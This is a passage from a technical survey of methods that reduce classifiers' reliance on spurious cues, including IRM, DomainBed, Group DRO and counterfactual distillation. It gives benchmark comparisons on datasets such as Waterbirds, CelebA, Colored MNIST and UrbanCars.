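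CHORD, the 2026 successor from the same team, also uses other pretrained networks, such as CLIP and DINO, to split each class into typical and unusual examples. It checks each split in the original network's features by removing the difference between the two sets and keeping the unusual examples that move back to their own class. Examples supported by more networks generally count more when the classifier is retrained. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original network's split alone and 89.1% with all the networks. It fell to 75.3% when random splits replaced those of the six pretrained networks, so the added networks supply useful information.

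MARLA, the method of Gourabathina and colleagues, uses errors but limits how far they can move the classifier. It gives more weight to examples whose correct label has a low probability, finds the few directions along which their features vary most, and changes the classifier only along those directions. Wrong labels can still lead to bad corrections. On Waterbirds, MARLA reached 90.1%, compared with 82.0% when the whole last layer could change.

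| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, class labels only | 90.3 | 72.2 |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| DFR, group labels | 92.9 | 88.3 |

The Waterbirds column gives little evidence about whether these methods can find unknown cues, because all of them except MARLA retrain on the validation pictures, whose backgrounds are already balanced, and class labels alone are enough to reach 90% there. CelebA is a better test, and the new methods gain 10 to 17 points over balancing by class on it.

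Small differences between these figures mean little because they come from different papers. Evidential Alignment, another method that doesn't use group labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 84.4% on CelebA in the CHORD paper and 65.7% in Gourabathina and colleagues' rerun. *Let Samples Speak* also lists JTT's 81.1% among results obtained without group labels, although Liu and colleagues used group labels for tuning.

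### Testing whether the features had to change

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) can be used to test any debiasing module. A developer fits a new last layer on balanced data for both an ordinary network and one with the module, then compares their performance. If the ordinary network performs as well as the one with the module, the features did not need to change.

Izmailov and colleagues ran this test on Group DRO. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. With a refitted last layer, Group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across their image and text datasets, none of the reweighting methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. The best Group DRO networks gained nothing from a new last layer, so Group DRO had mainly learned a better weighting of much the same features as ordinary training.

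NSF, which does change the features, gives a more mixed result. On Waterbirds, retraining only the classifier on the resampled examples raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%. Transforming the features as well added another 4.5 points, for 91.4%, but DFR with group labels reached 92.9% without changing the features. On this dataset, the transformation seems to compensate more for errors in guessing the groups than for information missing from the features.

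Passing the test does not mean the cue is gone from the features. A module that removes it may still be worth having, because Orgad and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on skewed data is risky. The test also requires balanced examples with cue labels, and it covers only the labelled cue.

Refitting the last layer only partly reduces an ImageNet network's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and measured how often a ResNet-50 classified them by shape. The ordinary network did so 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

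## Using several training domains to tell stable cues from unstable ones

Most debiasing methods either need someone to identify the cue or assume it is whatever a network learns first. Data from several domains could replace that knowledge. A cue such as a swamp or a hospital's scanner may predict the label in every domain, but its reliability usually varies between them, while the signal should be about equally reliable in all of them.

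### One dataset, two explanations

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why a single dataset is not enough. Their example has two labels and two features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a digit:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different pairs of equally large domains produce exactly this mixture:

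| Which feature is the signal | Shape matches, domain 1 / domain 2 | Colour matches, domain 1 / domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% |
| Colour | 80% / 70% | 85% / 85% |

Once the two domains are mixed without labels, no algorithm can tell whether colour or shape is the signal, however many examples it gets. A network that relies on colour will do well in a new domain if colour is the signal and may fail badly if shape is. If the domain labels are kept, the two cases are easy to tell apart. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of this kind, another division of the features into signal and cue produces the same data.

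One experiment tested several methods on two matching datasets of coloured digits. The stable cue was shape in one and colour in the other. In the test domain, the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), explained below, was the only method that received domain labels.

| Method | Shape is the signal | Colour is the signal |
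|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the signal alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL infers the domains from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained network and then learns features that are stable across them. On the first dataset, it does as well as IRM without any domain labels. But it treats whatever feature the ordinary network relies on as spurious. The ordinary network relies on colour in both datasets, and in the second, colour is the signal, so EIIL discards it and does much worse than chance. Just Train Twice and the other methods that learn from a first model's errors rely on a similar assumption. The assumption often holds, since simple cues are often spurious, but it can't be confirmed from the data.

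Lin and colleagues suggest using side information, such as the date or location of each picture, to sort examples into domains. Their method learns the split that makes the network's current features look as unstable as possible, while the network learns features that stay stable under that split. A person still has to supply side information that tracks changes in the cue.

### One classifier for every domain

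Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the idea of a stable feature into a training objective. They look for features on which one classifier is the best possible classifier in every training domain at once. With $R_e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, $f$ for the encoder and $c$ for the classifier, the problem is

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\sum_e R_e(c\circ f)\quad\text{such that}\quad c\in\arg\min_{c'}R_e(c'\circ f)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

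With the logistic loss, the best classifier outputs the true probability of each label given the features. The condition therefore requires that a given feature value imply the same label probabilities in every domain. If colour is right 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in another, the best score for a red digit is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ in the first and $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ in the second, and no single classifier can output both. If shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, the best score is 1.10 in both.

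This differs from the aim of an adversarial layer, which is to make the features themselves look alike across domains. It also differs from Group DRO with domains as groups, which minimises the largest domain loss. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the domain losses, which can still favour an unstable cue.

Solving the problem exactly would require finding the best classifier for every domain at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, instead multiplies the network's output $z(x)$ by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and checks whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in any domain:

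$$\sum_e\left[R_e(z)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\,z)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

If the derivative is zero, the output already has the right confidence for that domain. For a rule that outputs $+a$ or $-a$ according to one feature, and a feature that is right with probability $p$, the derivative works out as

$$a\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}-p\right).$$

The best colour rule for the two domains together has $a=1.73$, a confidence of 85%. That is 5 points too high where colour is right 80% of the time and 5 points too low where it is right 90% of the time, so both derivatives have size $1.73\times0.05=0.087$. The table compares this rule with others, with values summed over both domains.

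| Rule | Loss | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour together | 0.71 | 0.0067 |
| Colour only | 0.85 | 0.0150 |
| Shape only | 1.12 | 0 |
| Always zero | 1.39 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects the rule in the top row. The penalties are so small that shape alone beats it only when the weight $\lambda$ is above about 60. IRMv1 should still succeed here with a very large $\lambda$, because among rules based on shape and colour that treat both labels alike, only the last two in the table have a penalty of exactly zero, and shape has the lower loss of the two.

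### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built *Colored MNIST* with a stable cue, digit shape, and an unstable one, colour. They give the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

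| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape | 75 | 75 |

The ordinary network scored above 85% in training, the most that colour alone allows, so it must also have memorised some examples. Compared with that network, IRM scored almost 17 points lower in the training domains and 50 points higher in the test domain. It came fairly close to the greyscale network, for which the researchers had already removed the unstable cue, colour.

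The flipped labels make colour an unusual shortcut. In the frog example, the signal always predicts the correct label, and a network relies on the background because it is easier to learn. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, so a network that learned both features perfectly would still use colour whenever the two indicated different labels. Success on Colored MNIST therefore does not show that IRM can counter simplicity bias.

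It also helps that shape has the same relation to the label in every domain, which is not true of every useful signal. Suppose that at two hospitals, a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. At the hospital where 10% of patients are ill, a patient with the sign has a 47% chance of having the disease; at the one where 60% are ill, the chance is 92%. IRM would penalise the sign as unstable. Matching features within each class, which worked for adversarial layers, would not penalise it. Arjovsky and colleagues expect stable relations mainly where the label depends on the input, as when people label photos by looking at them, and less so where the input depends on the label, as when a disease causes what an X-ray shows.

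IRM has performed worse on other coloured-digit datasets. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the original IRM code on a different version, in one case with two colours per label, split 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a greyscale network solved the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found cases where IRMv1 failed, most visibly when colour was the signal.

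*Risk extrapolation*, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), replaces IRM's gradient penalty with the variance of the losses across domains:

$$\sum_e R_e+\lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

A rule based on colour has a higher loss in a domain where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time than in one where it does so 90% of the time, while a rule based on shape has the same loss in both domains and incurs no penalty.

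### How many domains are enough

Two domains are enough for Colored MNIST because colour is a single property. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed cues with many dimensions. In their model, the signal and the cue are both normally distributed around averages that depend on the label. The signal's averages are the same in every domain, but the cue's differ.

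If the features are linear in the signal and the cue, and the cue has $d$ dimensions, IRM is guaranteed to find the signal only with more than $d$ training domains. With $d$ or fewer, some features that use the cue satisfy IRM's condition exactly and have a lower loss than the signal alone, so IRM selects them.

For example, suppose a network can measure how green and how wet a background is, with equal noise in both measurements:

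| Domain | Frogs: green, wet | Birds: green, wet | Sum for frogs / birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | −2, −1 | 3 / −3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 3 / −3 |

Greenness and wetness are each unstable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both domains, so IRM can't distinguish the sum from a real property of frogs. A third domain where frogs average 2 for green and 2 for wet would break the pattern, since the sum would be 4. Real backgrounds vary in far more than two ways, but typical research datasets have only a handful of domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, when the cue is strong enough, IRM's condition allows a classifier that ignores the signal and still makes fewer errors in the training domains than a classifier that uses only the signal.

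For non-linear networks, more training domains may not help unless they cover nearly all the conditions the network will encounter. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the signal near the cue values of the training domains, and uses the cue everywhere else, as an ordinary network would. Almost all training examples fall near those values, so the network's use of the cue elsewhere barely affects the penalty. In one case covered by their theorem, with a 100-dimensional cue, the network uses the cue on at most about four training examples in a million. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it uses the cue on almost every example, and it gets nearly all of them wrong if the link between cue and label is reversed there.

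The proof shows that IRM's objective permits such a network, but not that gradient descent would find it. Real networks may well generalise more smoothly than this one. But IRM was supposed to guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar domains, and the result removes that guarantee for the networks people use in practice. The same argument applies to risk extrapolation and several similar objectives.

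### DomainBed

*Domain generalisation* means training a model on several domains to predict well in a new one, without any data from the new one. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for it and had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 14 of these algorithms under identical conditions in a test suite called DomainBed.

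They used seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, rotated digits, and PACS, which contains photos, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they held out every domain in turn as the test domain and trained on the others. Each algorithm got 20 random choices of settings per test domain, and the researchers repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all. They chose among the 20 in three ways:

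- **Training-domain validation** picks the network that does best on held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** picks the settings that do best when one training domain plays the part of the new one.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the network that does best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a fair benchmark, because a developer would not have those examples.

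The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets for some of the methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
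| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ordinary training by more than one point. However, in their own results CORAL is 1.8 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out validation, though they report that no improvement was statistically significant. They also compared ordinary training with the best published result on each of four datasets. Ordinary training averaged 81.9%, and the best published results averaged 81.6%.

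The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the average for ordinary training by 3.7 points. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that a better base network improves worst-group accuracy more than most debiasing methods do.

DomainBed does not prove that the specialised algorithms are useless. Many of them can behave almost like ordinary training if the search sets their penalty close to zero, which makes a tie more likely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their negative result holds only for the settings they tested, and they question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photos to recognise cartoons.

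### Choosing a model can bring the shortcut back

The averages conceal a large difference on Colored MNIST:

| Method | Training-domain | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 67.7 |
| Risk extrapolation | 51.8 | 67.0 |

IRM and risk extrapolation score nine to ten points higher than ordinary training, but only if the researcher uses the test domain to choose the settings. On held-out examples from the two original training domains, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%, so a researcher who picks the network with the highest validation accuracy will pick one that uses colour, even if IRM has also produced one that uses shape.

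These scores can't be compared directly with IRM's original 66.9%, because DomainBed averages over all three choices of test domain, and two of them are easier. When the domain with reversed colours is part of the training data, colour predicts the label correctly in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so using it would do little to improve accuracy in ordinary training. A network that scored 75% in those two cases and 10% in the third would average 53%, close to the 51.5% that ordinary training reached.

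This also suggests a simpler remedy than a special loss, which is to add a training domain in which the cue misleads. One such domain may help more than several in which the cue is only a little weaker. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in that domain, accuracy in the reversed domain remained far below accuracy in the others. When colour was reversed in the new domain too, the gap shrank considerably for all the baseline methods.

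Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings, and that papers clearly mark results that relied on the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that DomainBed is still too lenient, because information about the test domain can leak in through pretrained weights as well as through model selection. Pretraining on web data has increased this leakage. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out that web-scale datasets cover so many styles of image that they may already include the supposedly new domain. For example, a model like CLIP may do well on sketches because it was trained on many of them.

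### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful cues

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which extends DomainBed's approach to models that combine several types of input, still takes the 2021 study to show that most earlier gains came from inconsistent testing. The tie may also have occurred because relying on shortcuts hardly lowers accuracy on the test domains. Ye and colleagues had found that PACS and VLCS, another of the seven datasets, mainly introduce new kinds of image, while Colored MNIST changes the link between cue and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew much the same distinction in an earlier version of their paper. If only one of the seven datasets tests for shortcuts directly, the average over all seven can be a poor measure of how well a method avoids them.

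Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) develop this criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, the models that do best on familiar data also do best in the new domain, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers have taken it as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which testing in a new domain can reveal reliance on a spurious cue, and show that the pattern should disappear under those conditions. The pattern still appears on most leading benchmarks, so they are poor tests of whether removing a cue helps.

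The digits show how a cue can become less reliable without doing harm. The table compares a network that uses only colour with one that uses only shape, in two possible test domains.

| Network | Training domains | Colour right 80% of the time | Colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85 | 80 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

In the 80% domain, colour is less reliable than in training but still more accurate than shape, so the network with the better training accuracy also has the better test accuracy. A debiasing method that worked perfectly would look like a failure. Shape is the better predictor only if colour is right less than 75% of the time. A benchmark therefore rewards debiasing only if the cue becomes less useful than the signal, which is a much stronger requirement than that the domains look different.

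If this is right, the tie on DomainBed is only weak evidence against methods such as IRM, though it doesn't support them either. The proofs by Rosenfeld and colleagues still hold, since they don't depend on any benchmark. The later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few datasets that meet its conditions and recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

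A follow-up paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that some existing benchmarks do contain harmful cues and that averaging hides them. It introduces OODSelect, a gradient-based search for subsets of the test domain where "accuracy on the line" breaks down, and reports such subsets in widely used benchmarks. The pictures in these subsets have recognisable content in common, so a shared cue is a more plausible explanation than the search having collected mislabelled or odd pictures that good models happen to get wrong.

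## What independent comparisons found

Most of the results above come from papers that introduce a method, and each used its own network, data and tuning procedure. A few studies have run several methods under one protocol, as DomainBed did for methods that use several training domains. These comparisons also test conditions that method papers tend to avoid, such as several cues at once or a validation set with almost no conflicting examples.

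### Seven cues at once

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a digit dataset called Biased MNIST with seven cues. The ReBias paper's dataset of the same name is different and has only one cue. Each picture is a 3×3 grid with a handwritten digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. The cues are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of the distractors, and the type and colour of a texture. Each cue matches the digit in 70% of the training pictures and only at random in the test pictures. Each cue alone is weakly tied to the digit, but if the cues vary independently, a vote among all seven would give the right digit in about 97% of the training pictures.

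The study compared ordinary training with seven methods. Five of them use cue labels: weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size, Group DRO, RUBi, an adversarial layer called Learning Not to Learn, and IRM with groups as domains. The other two, Learning from Failure (LfF) and spectral decoupling, do not use them. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so the network keeps learning after it has fitted the easy examples. The third dataset, GQA-OOD, contains questions about pictures, and its score is the mean of two accuracies, one for questions with common answers and one for questions with rare answers. The table shows average group accuracy. For methods with cue labels, the last two columns average over runs with different cues labelled.

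| Method | Cue labels | CelebA | Seven-cue digits | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group weighting | yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Adversarial layer | yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | no | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

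Group weighting, Group DRO and RUBi gained seven to eight points on CelebA, which has four groups. On the other two datasets, every method that used cue labels did worse than ordinary training. Shrestha and colleagues ran the CelebA and GQA-OOD experiments only once, so small differences there mean little, but some of these losses exceed 15 points.

To see which cues the networks used, the team compared accuracy on pictures where a cue pointed to the right digit with accuracy on the rest. Group weighting, Group DRO and RUBi had a small gap for the labelled cue and large gaps for the hidden ones. The digit's position was an exception, with gaps of only 2.2 to 8.7 points, probably because convolutional networks represent location poorly. When the team added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the networks relied more on position, and the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

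Every method that used cue labels scored below ordinary training however many cues the team labelled, and Group DRO, RUBi and IRM got worse as the number rose. With all seven cues labelled, there are ten million combinations of cue values, and most of them have no training picture. On GQA-OOD, Group DRO's score also fell, from 46.9% with two groups to 10.8% with 115, and RUBi's fell from 44.1% to 5.6%.

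### Suppressing one of two cues

When a method removes one cue, the network may rely on another instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, their dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds next to another object. The network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Both cues mislead in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

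The next table shows accuracy on data like the training data and on pictures where one or both cues mislead. "Equal groups" means discarding pictures until all groups are the same size.

| Method | Cues labelled | Like training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
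| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Equal groups | background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Equal groups | object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |

In every row with one labelled cue, accuracy rose when only that cue was misleading and fell when only the other was. Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the unlabelled shortcut, but it could happen without the network giving that cue more weight. After ordinary training, a familiar background can outweigh a misleading object, and a network that has stopped using the background loses that help. The results for equal groups fit this explanation, since accuracy with a misleading object was about the same whether the background was misleading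 (56.8%) or not (56.2%). Accuracy when both cues were misleading also rose in all six rows, so total reliance on the two cues probably fell. The model is still worse than before for a developer whose new data contain familiar backgrounds and unfamiliar objects.

Methods that guess the groups from a first model's errors are also sensitive to how long that model trains. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when its first stage lasted one pass, and did the opposite when it lasted two.

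The method that beat BAdd on UrbanCars was the team's own, *Last Layer Ensemble*, which scored 90.8% on images where both cues mislead. It alters copies of the training images in a different way for each cue and trains a separate last layer on each kind of alteration. Another classifier predicts which alteration a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The method needs no cue labels, but developers must know every type of cue in advance.

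The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none in the validation set do. When the team put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP lost only about four points, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points with the watermark. Carton pictures in LAION, a collection used to train some versions of CLIP, have such watermarks too.

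The evidence that suppressing one cue strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on restyled images, which counters the texture shortcut, increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images.

The compression layer of Stojnić and colleagues had the opposite effect, also reducing sensitivity to other image settings. Those settings all leave fine traces in the pixels, while recognizing a cow and recognizing an alley require different features. But the traces are not all alike. Adding blur to the training images clearly reduced sensitivity to processing such as compression but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings.

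The training procedures differ as well. The methods in the UrbanCars table learn from class labels, so a network that stops using one predictive cue can lower its loss by using another. The compression layer's loss contains no class labels, so using another predictive cue does not lower it. The cues in UrbanCars are also far more strongly linked to the label (Cramér's V of 0.90) than compression is in ImageNet (0.047). To find out which difference matters, an experiment would have to link two kinds of pixel trace to the label separately and suppress only one while the classifier trains.

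### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

The largest of these comparisons is SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard* (2023). They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and X-rays. They tried 16 random choices of settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then reran the best one with three random seeds.

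They distinguish four problems that can make a model fail on a group. In the frog example, the background might predict the label (a spurious correlation), one background might be rare for frogs and birds alike (attribute imbalance), frogs might be rare (class imbalance), or the test might contain a background that was absent from training (attribute generalisation). For each problem, they rebalanced the data either while training the encoder or while training the final classifier, and measured the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training:

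| Problem | Rebalancing for the encoder | Rebalancing for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For shortcuts, this agrees with the finding that features from ordinary training are often good enough but the last layer uses them badly. But a new last layer did not help groups that were merely rare, and no rebalancing helped with a new background, which is the case closest to a hospital that contributed no data.

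In the main results, the cue is unlabelled in both the training and validation data, so group DRO and deep feature reweighting treat each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets and the average over all 12. CXRMultisite and CheXpert contain chest X-rays, MultiNLI is the sentence-pair task called MNLI earlier, and Living17 tests recognition of unfamiliar animal subtypes. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures for JTT and deep feature reweighting are the same as in Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison.

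| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 50.1 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 13.7 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
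| Average of all 12 | 59.9 | 52.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

Deep feature reweighting had the highest average, but its entire advantage came from the first four datasets. On the other eight, it averaged about half a point worse than ordinary training. LfF, which clearly performed best on the seven-cue digits, had the lowest average of any method in this setting.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, where precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. In medical use, this could mean that a model misses fewer sick patients but sends more healthy ones for further tests. More varied pretraining data consistently raised worst-group accuracy on images.

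Two comparisons from 2026 cover newer settings, although both come from papers that also propose their own methods. *UNMASK* (2026) tested debiasing on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, deep feature reweighting did best, with a worst-group accuracy of about 72% for both models. A product-of-experts variant scored 62% to 65%. On sentence-pair tasks, the product of experts did better than reweighting. With RoBERTa, it gained four points over ordinary training on HANS. Deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer, lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. LEACE lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 15 points.

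*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared methods on a frozen CLIP network. On UrbanCars, CLIP without training on the task was right 50% of the time overall and 0% in the worst group, where both cues mislead. RoboShot, which adjusts CLIP's features using descriptions from a language model, also scored 0% in that group. FairerCLIP, which learns new mappings for the image and text features, reached 58.1%. Guessing would also be right 50% of the time, so CLIP's 0% score may partly reflect an unfamiliar task. Still, models pretrained on web data can clearly need debiasing.

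### Eight conflicting pictures per group

Many hospitals have far less data than these benchmarks provide. Delzer and Bender designed their 2026 comparison around that problem, with five image datasets, each with one cue:

- **Squares** shows a small square whose brightness determines the label. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling** has a watermark whose opacity is the cue.
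- **CelebA Blond** uses gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17** contains tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts.
- **Follicles** contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The cue is their size.

The researchers made two versions of every dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label 98% of the time in both classes, as in the table of frogs and birds. In the asymmetric version, one class has both cue values equally often, and only the other class has a rare group. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, which leaves 8 training images and 2 validation images in each rare group. Follicles has 1,507 images, with at least 93 training images per group. For each version, they trained one ResNet-18 from scratch in the ordinary way, then applied every correction method to that same network.

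Four of the methods need group labels: deep feature reweighting, Group DRO, and the two ClArC methods, which project out the cue's direction (P-ClArC) or penalise sensitivity to it (RR-ClArC). The fifth, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), creates the missing images instead:

1. A generative model learns to produce images like those in the training set.
2. For each image, it searches for a small, realistic change that makes the biased network change its answer.
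3. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
4. If it does not, the image joins the training data with its original label. The method discards the other altered images.
5. The network trains again on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a network recognises frogs by the swamp around them. The smallest change that makes it classify the image as a bird may be to replace the swamp with sky. The teacher still labels the new image a frog, which adds a frog against the sky to the training data. The method can therefore work even if the original data contain no conflicting examples.

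The table shows average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. Methods that need group labels used the true ones. The last row averages over all nine versions.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
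| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
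| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

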